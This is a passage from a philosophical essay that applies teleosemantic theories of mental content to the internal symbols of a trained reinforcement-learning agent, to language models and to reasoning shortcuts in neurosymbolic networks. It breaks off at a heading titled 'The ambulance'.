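For Ruth Millikan, a representation is a message from a producer to a consumer, and evolution or learning has shaped the two to work together. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps its tail on the water, and other beavers dive for cover. The splash means whatever had to be true for diving to help beavers survive in the way it did in the past, which is that danger was nearby. It can mean danger even if false alarms are common, as long as the splash coincided with danger often enough for diving to be worthwhile.

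The same method applies inside a single animal. A frog's visual system produces a signal, and the mechanism that shoots out the tongue consumes it. That mechanism's job is to feed the frog, which it can do in the usual way only if there is food where the tongue lands. Millikan therefore takes the signal to mean "frog food", although the frog's eyes can't detect nutritional value. In the key agent, the encoder produces S and the policy consumes it. Walking to an object earned a reward only when the object was a key, which suggests that S means "key".

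Paul Pietroski invented creatures called kimu to show how strange such results can be. Kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red. Those kimu enjoy the state, so each morning they climb the nearest hill to see the red sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. Millikan's theory implies that the state means "no snorf here". Yet a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and it would walk straight up to a red flag planted in the middle of a pack of them. Millikan accepts this result and replies that what a state represents can differ from the properties that cause it. Otherwise, she argues, a tortoise could not recognize food, since being nutritious is not a visible property.

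Karen Neander looks instead at the system that produces a sensory state. On her theory, the state represents whatever that system has the function of responding to. Natural selection can favour a visual system only for sensitivities it has. A frog's visual system responds to small, dark, moving things whether or not they are nutritious, so its signal means something like "small, dark, moving thing". The signal can still be wrong, as when frogs with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own legs. Neander argues that scientists need the contents her theory assigns to explain how vision works, since they think the brain represents an object's visible features first and works out their significance afterwards. If we extend the theory to the key agent, it suggests that the symbol means "red object", because the encoder responds to colour.

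Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, starts from what the whole system achieves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his theory has three requirements. First, the system must produce some outcome robustly, meaning in response to different inputs and in different conditions. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes doesn't qualify, but one that also responds to changes in light just about does. Second, something must have stabilized the outcome, such as natural selection, learning from feedback, or the outcome's contribution to keeping the organism alive. Third, the system must produce the outcome through internal states that stand in useful relations to the world. This relation is often a correlation, in which case the state's content is the condition whose correlation with the state explains how the system achieved the outcome.

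The key agent's outcome is reaching keys. This outcome is robust if the agent reaches keys from many starting points and viewing angles, and reward has stabilized it. S's correlation with what was in front of the agent explains the agent's success. Shea's theory suits neural networks because it doesn't require us to divide a system into a part that sends messages and a part that reads them. In a network that learns as a whole, each middle layer does both. Some critics think his conditions are too weak because systems that don't represent anything can meet them.

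### Whether gradient descent is selection

All these theories need a process that keeps things because of their effects. Natural selection is the standard example, and the training of a neural network is different in several ways. A typical update to a weight *w* is

*w* ← *w* − η ∂*L*/∂*w*

where *L* is the loss, a measure of how badly the network is doing, and η sets the size of the step. The derivative gives the rate at which the loss would change if the weight increased slightly, so each weight moves in the direction that should reduce the loss.

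Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, regard training as a form of artificial selection. Configurations of weights that reduce error tend to persist, much as traits that raise fitness do. They think the main difference from evolution is that mutations are random, whereas a training step moves the weights directly towards lower loss. They don't think this difference matters, because both processes create a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

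The randomness of mutations does seem irrelevant. A breeder who could choose mutations in advance would still end up with dogs whose noses were for tracking. A more serious difference is that gradient descent usually has no population. Natural selection acts on variants that existed, but a training step computes what a slightly different network would have done and then builds that network. When a weight changes, its new value has no past effects, so it can't have been kept because of them.

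But it soon acquires some. Training continues for many more steps, and if the new weight made things worse, later updates would tend to reverse it. This is similar to maintenance selection in biology, which preserves a trait by weeding out harmful new mutations. The philosopher Justin Garson has also argued for a looser notion of selection, which requires only that some things last longer than others because of their effects, not that they copy themselves. He proposed it for the brain, but it fits neural networks well.

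Not everything that lasts because of its effects has a function. If a gas hose leaks, the fumes may overcome whoever comes to mend it, so the leak lasts because of what it does. Yet poisoning people isn't its function. Shea deals with such cases by listing the particular processes that confer functions, including learning from feedback. Butlin argues that learning belongs on the list because, like natural selection, it can build up complex adaptations and lets a system achieve results in varied conditions. He adds that learning mechanisms themselves have functions, which evolution or a designer gave them; the gas leak has none of these features.

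There is a good case that training can confer functions, but not every part of a trained network has one. A unit may keep roughly the response it had at random initialization because it never affected the loss. Another may respond to red only because it shares weights with a unit whose response to red lowers the loss. Like the noise a heart makes, these responses have no function. An overseer who finds a unit that correlates with keys would still need evidence that the correlation helped the network during training.

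### Encoders that reward never shaped

In some agents, such as the one Vakhitov and colleagues built with a frozen encoder, reward does not influence the symbols. If the key agent had an encoder like this, training would have kept the features behind S because they helped to reproduce pixels.

That gives the encoder a function, but perhaps not one that concerns keys or even objects. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière reach a similar conclusion about CLIP, a model that learns to match images with their captions. They find nothing in this training that would give CLIP's internal states the function of tracking things in the world. In a 2026 summary of the paper, they add that a model with image input needs the right learning history to represent more than patterns of pixels.

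Suppose glare on the stones puts a reddish patch in the image, and the frozen encoder records the patch accurately. The encoder has then done what it was trained to do, so there would be no error under Neander's theory, which bases content on the producer's function. An encoder that loses a small cube, as in the robotics study described earlier, may likewise be performing its own function well.

Dretske's account gives a different result because it does not require reward to shape the indicator itself. The bird's visual state existed before the bird tasted its first pellet, and reward only connected that state to pecking. Similarly, the frozen encoder supplies a ready-made state, and reward connects it to walking. S therefore acquires the function of indicating keys, or red objects, when the policy starts to rely on it, and S misrepresents the stones in glare. The comparison is imperfect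 because evolution shaped the bird's eyes partly by how well they helped its ancestors find food, and nothing comparable happened to the encoder.

Millikan's theory is harder to apply because it needs a producer and a consumer that some process has fitted to each other, and here only the policy has adapted. The engineers' choice of encoder may fill this gap. If they try five encoders and keep the one with which the agent earns the most reward, that encoder is there because of its effects on reward. This selection among actual variants is closer to biological selection than gradient descent is, but it acts on whole encoders, so it gives little basis for assigning a function to any one symbol. Engineers might instead intend the encoder to detect objects. Shea allows functions that come from design, but a theory that relies on them can't explain where meaning originally comes from, since the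 designers' intentions already have content.

The same point applies to larger systems. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss SayCan, a robot that uses a language model to break an instruction such as "bring me an apple" into steps. The robot's successes and failures never change the language model's weights, so moving through a real room gives the model no new functions. Coelho Mollo and Millière contrast SayCan with an agent that Hill and colleagues trained in a virtual 3D environment in 2020. The agent first looked at unfamiliar objects and received their names, such as "dax". The objects were then moved to random places, and the agent earned rewards for following instructions such as "pick up a dax". Coelho Mollo and Millière have little doubt that the agent's internal states refer to those virtual objects, because it had to identify the right objects to succeed.

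### Copies, mimics and Swampman

If history determines content, two physically identical systems can differ in what they represent. The best-known example is Swampman, which the philosopher Donald Davidson introduced in 1987. Swampman is an exact replica of Davidson, formed by coincidence from particles in a swamp. He behaves just as Davidson would, but he has no evolutionary past and has never learned anything. According to standard teleosemantics, his parts therefore have no functions and his brain states mean nothing. Many people find this very hard to believe.

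Some defenders, such as Millikan and Neander, reply that the intuition is mistaken. They compare a Swampman with thoughts to water that isn't H₂O, which people in 1700 could imagine but which could never have existed. David Papineau says that the theory describes what representation is in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. Others change the theory of function. Bence Nanay says that a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness, regardless of history. Swampman's states would then have content immediately, but this theory of function has drawn heavy criticism.

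A copy of the key agent should inherit S's function, even though the copy itself has never been through training. Davidson's Swampman explicitly arises by coincidence, but the copy has its weights because training produced them in the original. Likewise, a heart has its function because of what earlier hearts did, though it did not itself go through natural selection before it started to beat. An agent should also keep S's function if its engineers freeze its weights so that it can no longer learn.

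The network equivalent of Swampman would have weights that came from a random number generator and happened to match those of a trained network. With a million weights of 16 bits each, the chance of this is about one in 10 to the power of 4.8 million, so an overseer does not need to plan for it.

Mimics are a more realistic case than Swampman. Butlin considers a system that learns by supervised training to reproduce the choices of a reinforcement-learning agent. He uses it to argue that whether something is an agent depends on its history, but the example also matters for content. Suppose we train a mimic on the finished key agent's choices for the original thousand objects, which include walking to 490 keys and to 10 stones in glare. A symbol that turned on for those 10 stones lowered the key agent's reward, but the corresponding symbol raises the mimic's score, because the mimic is scored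 on matching the key agent. If selected function fixes content, the key agent is wrong about the stones and the mimic is right, although they behave identically. The function of the mimic's symbol is to indicate something like "object that the key agent would approach". Similarly, a student who memorizes a teacher's answers, including the mistakes, succeeds at a different task from the teacher's.

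### Language models and borrowed feedback

Text-only language models are a harder test for the view that training confers functions, because they have no direct contact with the things they write about. In pretraining, such a model learns to predict the next piece of text. Developers then usually fine-tune it, often by having people compare its answers and rewarding the kind those people prefer.

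According to the published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), an internal state refers to something in the world if it carries information about that thing and a history of selection has given it the function of carrying that information. Language models plausibly meet the first condition, because people in contact with the world wrote their training text. Similarly, most people can think about enriched uranium without ever having been near it, because they learned of it from others.

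*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that current models have serious trouble meeting the second condition. It concludes that a pretrained model's internal states represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs, as expressed in text and ratings, so they still don't represent the world itself. *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* (Cojocariu, 2026) makes the related objection that teleosemantics became credible as an account of organisms that had to feed and flee, whereas a language model's selection history is connected to the world through human raters.

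One reply is that tracking the world can be a means of predicting text. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model will predict a physics textbook better if it has some grasp of physics, so training for prediction can select for states that track physical facts. Their main evidence is Othello-GPT, a small model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. They then trained classifiers, called probes, to read the contents of each square from the model's internal activity, and the best probes had an error rate of 1.7%. When Li and colleagues edited this activity to change the state of a square, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, so the model was using the board information.

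This is good evidence for a function that goes beyond counting which moves tend to follow which, but weaker evidence about text in general. A list of legal Othello moves determines the position on the board, so a model can't do better by tracking the list and getting the board wrong. Ordinary text, however, contains popular errors. If most documents repeat a false date for a battle, a model lowers its loss by predicting the false date, and a state that helped it do so would have the function of tracking what people write. Coelho Mollo and Millière make the claim about pretraining mainly for restricted domains such as games.

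They put more weight on fine-tuning for factual accuracy. If raters prefer true answers, internal states that help the model give true answers will persist, and their success depends on how the world is. According to *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), this requires the model to have functions directed at particular things in the world, and representing those things must help to fulfil them. The ICML paper objects that the reward depends on what the raters believe. When raters are wrong, they prefer a false answer they find convincing to a true one.

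How damaging this is depends on how the raters reach their judgments. A rater who answers from memory rewards agreement with common opinion. But if the rater looks up the battle in an archive or runs the program the model wrote, the reward depends on a result that could have surprised everyone, so it seems artificial to say that training selected only for agreement with the rater. That description seems even less apt for automatic tests, which can reward the model without anyone forming a belief about the answer. Coelho Mollo and Millière also point to newer robot models trained on images, language and the robot's own movements together, in which at least some internal states persist because they help the robot act successfully.

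Another reply relies less on raters. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) considers whether a model's states could represent things in the world by being related to one another as those things are, like points on a map. Such a match is not enough, because the same pattern of relations can fit many different things. The model would also have to exploit the match, and the match would have to explain the model's success at the task. The paper treats this as a real possibility for models trained only on text. But success at a text task could still mean agreement with the text, so the problem of the false date applies here too.

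Most of this dispute does not apply to the key agent, because its reward came from the keys themselves. It would apply if the overseers had instead watched recordings and rewarded the agent whenever it appeared to have reached a key. If a stone shaped like a key had fooled them every time, approaching it would have earned as much reward as approaching a real key, and S could have acquired the function of indicating whatever looked like a key to the overseers.

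## How determinate a symbol's content can be

A frog shoots out its tongue when a fly passes, and it does the same when an experimenter pulls a small dark pellet past it. The brain signal behind the strike misrepresents the pellet if it means "fly" or "food", but it is accurate if it means "small dark moving thing", even though the frog gets nothing to eat. Philosophers who agree that natural selection gave the signal a function still disagree about which of these it means.

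Shea sets out a simplified version of the mechanism. The frog's retina has an array of cells, each of which triggers a strike at one location when its activity passes a threshold. The cells inhibit one another, so only one can trigger a strike at a time. A signal's content must include the location, since we couldn't explain how the tongue hits its target if every cell meant only "fly nearby". It is harder to settle what the signal represents as being at that location.

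### Coinciding properties and chains of causes

In Fodor's version of the problem, the flies in the frog's surroundings are exactly the small dark moving things there. No real pond is like this, but in the key agent's training the keys were exactly the red objects, so approaching red objects brought the same benefits as approaching keys.

A different kind of indeterminacy arises because each signal comes at the end of a chain of causes. Light reflects off the fly, forms a pattern on the retina and excites a cell, whose signal correlates with every earlier stage. Landau and Keren point out that the internal states of machine learning models also correlate with both near causes and distant objects. For S, the chain includes a red object, a red surface and a reddish patch of pixels. If someone paints a life-size red key on a white wall and S turns on, S is correct if it means "reddish patch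 in the image" or "red surface", but wrong if it means "red object", because only a painted wall is there. If a red lamp instead throws a spot on the bare white wall, S is correct only if it means "reddish patch in the image".

Grey keys don't help to decide whether S is about red patches, red surfaces or red objects, because S stays off for a grey key, which is correct in all three cases.

Dretske worried mainly about which cause in a chain of causes a symbol represents. His example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, was an ocean bacterium containing tiny magnets that pull it towards magnetic north, and so down into oxygen-free mud. We can use a bar magnet to lead it upwards to its death. The magnets have then failed if their function is to indicate where there is no oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Selection favoured both,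 since the magnets indicated where there was no oxygen by indicating the direction of the field. In 1986, Dretske proposed that a creature can represent the distant condition only if it can keep learning new ways to detect it. The bacterium can't do this, and neither can an agent with one camera that looks for one colour. Dretske later seems to have dropped the proposal as a general requirement.

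Neander and Shea have replies that work even with a single route. Neander says that a visual system responds to light as a means of responding to objects, and not the other way round, so its states represent the objects. Some critics doubt that this fits the rest of her theory. Shea appeals to how directly a correlation explains success. The signal's correlation with flies directly explains how the frog catches them, whereas its correlation with retinal patterns explains this only because those patterns correlate with flies.

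Both replies work fairly well for the key agent. Its reward depended on which object it reached, so training favoured a response to reddish light only because the light came from something worth reaching. They would not help with an encoder that learned only to reconstruct images.

### Buckner's dilemma

Buckner argues that Dretske's theory can't give a symbol both a definite content and a believable way to be wrong. The argument has five steps:

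1. A symbol's content is the condition it indicated when learning gave it control over behaviour.
2. Indication is either strict, so that P(F | S) = 1 during learning, or loose, so that a lower probability is enough.
3. If it is strict, the perfect correlation picks out a definite content, but the symbol can't be wrong until learning is over. Real learners make mistakes while they learn, and experts go on improving for decades.
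4. If it is loose, the symbol can be wrong during learning. But it then indicates many conditions at once to different degrees, and reinforcement learning responds only to how well each of them goes with reward.
5. So the theory can have definite contents or a realistic account of error, but not both.

The key agent is a problem whether or not indication is strict. If it is strict, "red object, or stone in glare" is the only one of our candidate contents that S indicated, because of the stones in glare, and under that content S raised no false alarms in training. If we set the glare aside, only Dretske's further requirement of a lawful connection separates "key" from "red object", so strict indication alone fixes content less definitely than Buckner allows.

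If indication can be loose, S's responses to stones in glare count as errors, as they should. But S indicated "key", "red object", "red key" and "object that brings a reward" equally well, with a probability of 0.98 for each, and nothing in the learning rule singled one out. Dretske noticed that without a definite function, we can excuse any apparent error by changing what we say the state was supposed to indicate. We can excuse S's response to red stones by saying that S was supposed to indicate red objects, so loose indication doesn't guarantee all the errors that Dretske wanted to allow.

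The fourth step is the weakest if we extend the argument to other theories of content. Reinforcement learning responds only to correlations with reward, but a theory can use facts that the learning process did not respond to. Millikan and Shea use facts about what made the behaviour succeed, and Neander uses facts about what the visual system responds to.

### Four verdicts on S

The table applies four theories to S. This assumes that reward shaped the encoder as well as the policy, and that S is about objects rather than light or pixels. For Dretske, the table uses the 1988 account with loose indication.

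| Theory | What S means | S on for a red stone | S off for a grey key | S on for a grey stone in glare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske | Unsettled between "key" and "red object" | No answer | No answer | Wrong |
| Millikan | "Key" | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Neander | "Red object" | Correct | Correct | Wrong |
| Shea | "Key", with slightly blurred edges | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

The stones in glare count as errors under all four theories. The theories differ only on kinds of object that never appeared in training, which are the ones an overseer most needs to know about.

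### Properties that never came apart

Suppose a second team trains another agent on the same thousand objects in the same order, but its program rewards touching anything red. Touching a red key still gives a reward of 1, and touching a grey stone still gives 0. Every update is the same as before, so the two agents finish with identical weights. Training could have favoured one property over the other only if some object had just one of them, and none did. So if we say that training selected S for indicating keys rather than red objects, we aren't describing anything training did to the agent.

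One reply appeals to what would have happened with other objects. A grey key would have earned the first agent a reward and a red stone would not, so the agent was rewarded for approaching keys because they were keys, not because they were red. But S would have stayed off for the grey key and turned on for the red stone, which by the same reasoning ties S to colour. The reward depends on whether the object is a key and S depends on its colour, and counterfactuals alone don't settle which dependence determines the content. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws a general distinction of this kind between principles based on information, which concern what causes a state, and principles based on use, which concern the processing and behaviour that the state drives.

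Theories of content still disagree even where two properties sometimes occur apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Neander's example of antelopes with an altered form of haemoglobin that increased their uptake of oxygen. This let them move to higher ground, where they found richer pasture, became healthier and had more young. Selection favoured the altered haemoglobin for all of these effects. Selection likewise favoured the frog's detector both because it responded to small dark moving things and because this got the frog fed. Neander derives the detector's content from the response, and Millikan from the feeding.

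Shea argues that a symbol's content should be determined by what explains the success of the behavior it guides. Fodor had claimed that if flies and small dark things always coincided, natural selection could not distinguish them. Shea replies that selection is a causal process, and that catching a fly helps a frog because the fly is nutritious, not because it is small and dark. The frog's strike was therefore not selected for catching small dark things.

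The key agent was rewarded because the object passed a program's check for being a key, and its twin because the object passed a check for being red. On this view, S means "key" in one agent and "red object" in the other, although their weights are identical. Anyone who already accepts that history fixes content can accept this too. But it means that an overseer could not find out what S means by studying the trained network alone, because the meaning depends on what the reward program checked.

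Neander objects that biologists want to know how a toad picks out its prey, and that they explain this by what its visual system can discriminate. *How Frogs See the World* likewise proposes judging theories of content by how well they fit our best scientific explanations of animal behaviour, instead of by intuition, and applies this test to Millikan's theory. Shea answers that we must distinguish what an animal represents from what it can tell apart. Otherwise we can't explain why a toad does badly in a place full of small dark moving things that aren't flies.

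This answer does not settle the case of the key agent. We can say that the agent fails in the new place because S misrepresents the stones as keys, or that S correctly marks the red objects and the policy approaches them because red objects used to be keys. Both explanations predict the same behaviour.

Another way to choose is to prefer natural properties, the kind that appear in causal explanations. This excludes contrived contents, such as "key, or red stone met after training", but doesn't decide between "key" and "red object", which are both ordinary. Martínez goes further and takes the content to be the natural kind that explains why the useful properties occur together. For the frog, that is "fly". Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* argues that existing accounts leave the problem unsolved, and develops a version of teleosemantics, based on explanation, that extends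 this approach to representations of things that aren't natural kinds. If the game's designers used one template to give every key its shape, colour and reward, the approach would presumably favour "key".

Shea has a good counterexample to it. An imaginary rainforest frog spawns in small pools, nearly all of them inside pitcher plants, and finds the pools by the look and smell of the plants. The plant explains why these cues occur together. But spawning would succeed just as well in a pool outside a plant, so Shea thinks the frog represents water.

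The philosopher Nicholas Agar instead combines the properties that contributed to selection, so that the frog's signal means "small, dark, moving frog food". The same approach gives S the content "red key". S then misrepresents red stones but correctly stays off for grey keys. This combination doesn't appear in the table.

### How much determinacy to expect

Shea accepts that some indeterminacy remains. On his account, the frog's signal doesn't mean "anything worth eating", because the frog has other signals for other prey, and giving them all the same content would miss the differences between them. But nothing decides between "fly" as a biological category and "flying nutritious object" as an ecological one. He calls the content "flyish". The signal may have both contents, or one definite content that our words are too precise to express. Either way, he thinks we have no reason to expect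 a finer distinction from a mechanism with so few parts.

More varied use makes a symbol's content more definite. Many animals can judge which of two collections has more members, and Shea argues that the states involved represent number and not total surface area. Surface area often correlates with number, but only number explains the animals' success across many kinds of collection. Connections between symbols also make content more definite. In one of Shea's cases, a brain network judges the colour of a cloud of dots. One of its states could mean either "most dots are red" or "the overall colour density is mostly red". Another could mean either that reward depends on the majority of dots or that it depends on the density. We can't read one state as being about the majority and the other as being about density, because that wouldn't explain the network's success. An overseer who labelled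 symbols one at a time would miss this constraint.

Bergman (2021) also accepts that the content of the frog's representation is indeterminate. He compares this indeterminacy to vagueness, argues that it need not extend to human beliefs and desires, and suggests that it explains why philosophers have never agreed about the frog.

How much indeterminacy matters depends on which contents remain possible. If S were unsettled between "key" and "thing that opens locks", an overseer could usually ignore it, because nearly every object the agent met would fit both or neither. The difference between "key" and "red object" matters more, because every red stone and every grey key fits one but not the other. If Dretske's account is correct and S is unsettled between these two, the label "key" is more definite than S's content, and it is equally accurate to say that the overseers should improve the detector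 or that they should correct the label.

### Content as the direction of error correction

Buckner's own theory derives a symbol's content from where learning is heading. It applies to learners that predict their own future input, such as Gluck and Myers's model of the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. The model takes in highly processed signals from all the senses, passes them through a narrow middle layer and predicts the next signals. It then adjusts its connections according to the difference between the prediction and the actual input. This separates patterns that predict different outcomes and, because the middle layer is narrow, merges patterns that predict the same outcome.

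A symbol's forward-looking content is the property that error correction would most likely bring it to indicate better than it does now, in the same environment, "if it is revised at all". Buckner's three-year-old daughter saw a tiger at the zoo and said, "Look at the big kitty!" She had never been able to tell cats from tigers, so her past abilities can't make this a mistake. But children reliably learn the difference once they discover such mistakes, so Buckner concludes that her symbol already meant "cat".

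A learner can detect an error without knowing the symbol's content, by comparing its predictions with simpler signals, so the account isn't circular. For example, someone who mistakes a plastic decoy for a duck expects quacking and feathers, and notices when they don't appear. Buckner excludes learning from a teacher's labels, because the teacher would already have to know the correct content.

Buckner supposes that no amount of evidence changes a frog's response to pellets. If so, frogs have no contents of this kind. Fodor similarly contrasted frogs, which keep snapping at pellets forever, with people, who can recover from their mistakes. On Buckner's view, a frog's signal can still have a simpler content that comes from evolution.

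His best evidence that the theory is useful comes from ravens, which guard the food they hide more carefully when another raven is watching. Sceptics thought the ravens might be responding only to the other bird's line of gaze. In 2016, Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner taught ravens to use a peephole to watch an experimenter hide food. Later, the ravens hid their own food near an open peephole while a loudspeaker played another raven's sounds. They behaved as they did when they could see another raven watching, although there was no gaze to follow.

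Buckner infers that they had represented seeing all along, because they could adopt a new cue for it. The experiment is good evidence that they represented more than gaze by the end, but weaker evidence about what they represented before, since learning to use the peephole might have changed the content.

To apply the theory to the key agent, suppose it keeps learning after the move. Each red stone brings no reward and lowers *V*(on), the reward the agent expects when S is on, by a tenth of its current value. After seven stones, *V*(on) has fallen from 0.98 to 0.47, and the agent stops approaching things that turn S on. Since *V*(off) is still about 0.02, it now approaches nothing and never discovers that grey keys are worth having. The agent has corrected its policy, but S has not changed and is not moving in any direction.

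A more capable agent might also predict how each object will look from close up, and adjust its encoder when a prediction is wrong. If S leads it to expect the shape of a key, red stones will produce errors, and the encoder may come to rely more on shape and less on colour. In that case S already means "key", and applying it to red stones is a mistake. But the result depends on what the agent predicts. If it predicts raw pixels, an object's overall colour may affect the error much more than a key's small teeth, and learning could make S a better detector of red.

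The result also depends on where the agent is. Buckner quotes William James, who asked whether we would ever distinguish cold from wet if all cold things were wet and all wet things cold. Redness and being a key always went together in the training environment, so the agent came under pressure to separate them only after the move. S's forward-looking content could therefore change as soon as the overseers moved the agent, before it met any new object. Buckner explicitly makes content relative to an environment, but this would be a problem for anyone who wanted to give S a lasting label.

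### Error as failed prediction

One reader, replying to *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, proposes a simpler test: a "horse" neuron that fires for a cow at night is mistaken if and only if it leads to bad predictions, such as about what a torch will reveal. If the observer confidently expects a horse and the torch reveals a cow, the neuron was wrong. If the observer thinks the torch is equally likely to reveal brown fur or black-and-white patches, the neuron may mean "horse, or cow at night".

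Unlike Buckner's theory, this doesn't require the learner to improve. Buckner considers a similar view by Bielecka and Miłkowski, who require only that an agent can detect its errors. Buckner adds that the agent must also be disposed to make those errors less likely in future.

By the prediction test, S appears to be mistaken about red stones, because when it is on, the agent expects a reward of 0.98 and receives nothing. But that expectation depends on both S's activation and the estimate that training attached to it. Someone who believes that brown mushrooms are safe will make a bad prediction about a poisonous brown mushroom, even if they see its color correctly. Likewise, S could be a correct "red object" symbol with an outdated estimate attached.

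More predictions would make it easier to locate the fault. Suppose S led the agent to expect a certain shape, a certain weight and a fit with the nearest lock. If all three expectations failed together, one error in S would be a simpler explanation than a separate error in each expectation. The key agent predicts only reward, so it provides no such evidence.

### Agents with frozen weights

Engineers often stop an agent's learning before they deploy it. S still keeps its selected function, and the prediction test still applies. The frozen agent's estimate is still 0.98 and the red stone still brings nothing, but the agent may no longer compare its estimate with the outcome, so an observer may have to.

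Buckner's theory is harder to apply. The clause "if it is revised at all" suggests we could ask how S would change if learning resumed. But the answer depends on how the engineers would resume training. If they retrained only the policy, S would not change. If they let reward adjust the encoder, S might move towards "key", and if they trained the encoder to predict pixels, it might move towards "red object". The same frozen weights would then have different contents depending on a training run that may never happen. Alternatively, we could treat the frozen agent like the frog. Buckner says we shouldn't give ambitious contents to agents that can't improve even when they have strong evidence of error. This is the more natural reading, and it implies that S has no forward-looking content once its weights are frozen.

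Some agents with frozen weights can still adapt. A recurrent network carries part of its internal activity from one step to the next, so it may respond differently to the tenth red stone than to the first. If it came to ignore red stones and look for the shape of a key, that would be a form of error correction, and Buckner's theory might apply to it.

Another reader of the dialogue asks whether function could depend on a symbol's future selection. On this view, taking a cow for a horse was a malfunction if it leads to an early death, or if the response disappears after a friend points out the horns. Frozen weights face no such selection, but the whole agent may, since its overseers could retire it for bringing back stones. Whether S was wrong on Monday would then depend on whether anyone inspected the stones on Friday, which is hard to believe.

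*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) suggests a standard that requires no further learning, so we can apply it to a network with frozen weights. If a network almost implements an algorithm for checking whether two shapes are the same, but treats one pair of different shapes as the same and gives the wrong answer, it is natural to say that it misrepresents that pair. However, we have to decide which algorithm to compare the network with. The algorithm that best fits the key agent is "walk to whatever turns S on", and S is never wrong by that standard. As with theories based on correlation, we need some other reason to prefer an algorithm that the agent sometimes fails to follow.

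## Reasoning shortcuts: counting the wrong meanings that training permits

Some networks have an obvious algorithm to compare them with, because their designers wrote it. In neurosymbolic AI, a network turns raw input into symbols, and a fixed set of logical rules turns the symbols into an answer. The designers name the symbols when they write the rules, but they usually train the network only on whether the final answers are right. We can then count the ways of matching the symbols to the world that would still make every answer right.

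A reasoning shortcut is a wrong matching of symbols to meanings that still gives right answers. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) showed how to count these shortcuts in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*.

### The extractor, the rules and the remapping

Suppose a model has to add two handwritten digits. The input *x* is a picture of a 4 next to a 5, and *g* = (4, 5) lists the concepts actually in the picture. The concept extractor *f* is a network that takes *x* and assigns a probability to each possible list *c* of learned concepts. The rules β turn a list of concepts into an answer, here β(*c*) = *c*₁ + *c*₂.

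The remapping α describes what the extractor does to concepts, leaving out the pixels. For each true list *g*, α(*g*) is the extractor's average output over all the inputs that show *g*. If the extractor works as intended, α(*g*) = *g*. A reasoning shortcut is any other α for which

β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*) for every *g* in the training data.

In their later review, Marconato and colleagues give an example with only two training pictures, each showing two digits and labelled with their sum. One shows 4 and 5 with the answer 9, and the other shows 3 and 2 with the answer 5. An extractor that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 gets both sums right. Ten pairs of digits sum to 9 and six pairs sum to 5, so 60 readings of these four digits fit the data, and 59 of them are wrong. Two more pictures are enough to exclude all 59. If one shows 5 and 5 with the answer 10, the extractor must read 5 as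 5, and therefore 4 as 4. If the other shows 5 and 3 with the answer 8, it must also read 3 as 3, and therefore 2 as 2.

### Why more data may not help

In that example the training set was too small. But often the rules themselves allow more than one meaning. Let *f*\* be the correct extractor. A model fits the data as well as possible if and only if β(*f*(*x*)) = β(*f*\*(*x*)) for practically every input. Training compares only the two sides of this equation, which can be equal even if *f* and *f*\* are different.

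The proof constructs such an *f*. Suppose the rules give the same answer for two different lists of concepts, *p* and *p*′, and *p* sometimes occurs. Let *f* match *f*\* except that it outputs *p*′ wherever *f*\* outputs *p*. Since β(*p*) = β(*p*′), every answer stays the same, so no amount of training data can show that *f* is wrong. But *f* is wrong about every input that shows *p*. In statistical terms, the correct extractor is not identifiable from the answers.

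This argument holds even when the data are clean and the rules are correct. It assumes that the network is flexible enough to compute *f*, and it shows only that a shortcut is possible, not that training will produce one. The experiments in the 2023 paper suggest that training often does, even with large and unbiased data sets.

### Counting shortcuts

To get a finite count, we consider only remappings that send each true list to exactly one learned list. If the training data include every possible list, each list can go to any list with the same answer. When *M* lists share an answer, each has *M* possible destinations, so there are *M*ᴹ ways to remap them. We multiply these numbers across all the answers to get the total count.

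The XOR rule takes two bits and returns 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. There are four lists of two bits, and so 4⁴ = 256 remappings. A remapping fits if it sends each list to one with the same answer. Two lists share each answer, so 2⁴ = 16 remappings fit, and 15 of them are wrong. One of the 15 sends (0, 0) and (1, 1) to (0, 0), and sends (0, 1) and (1, 0) to (0, 1). The first learned bit is then always 0 and the second is the answer itself, so the extractor computes XOR and the rule only returns the second bit.

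That requires a network that sees both bits at once. A shared network that reads each bit separately can only leave bits alone, flip them, always output 0 or always output 1. The last two don't fit because they make every XOR come out as 0. Flipping is the only wrong remapping that fits, because it doesn't change whether two bits are equal. With addition in place of XOR, flipping fails too, since two zeros sum to 0 and two ones sum to 2.

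The self-driving car with the unreliable "red light" label is a larger case. In a simplified version of the task, the car detects green lights, red lights and pedestrians. It may go only if there is a green light, no red light and no pedestrian, so one of the eight possible combinations means "go" and the other seven mean "stop". The "go" combination must map to itself, but each "stop" combination can map to any of the seven, so 7⁷ = 823,543 remappings fit the "go" and "stop" labels.

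| Rule | How the network reads the input | Remappings that fit | Wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of two bits | Both bits together | 16 | 15 |
| XOR of two bits | Each bit separately | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of two bits | Both bits together | 4 | 3 |
| Sum of two bits | Each bit separately | 1 | 0 |
| Stop or go | The whole scene together | 823,543 | 823,542 |

### The ambulance

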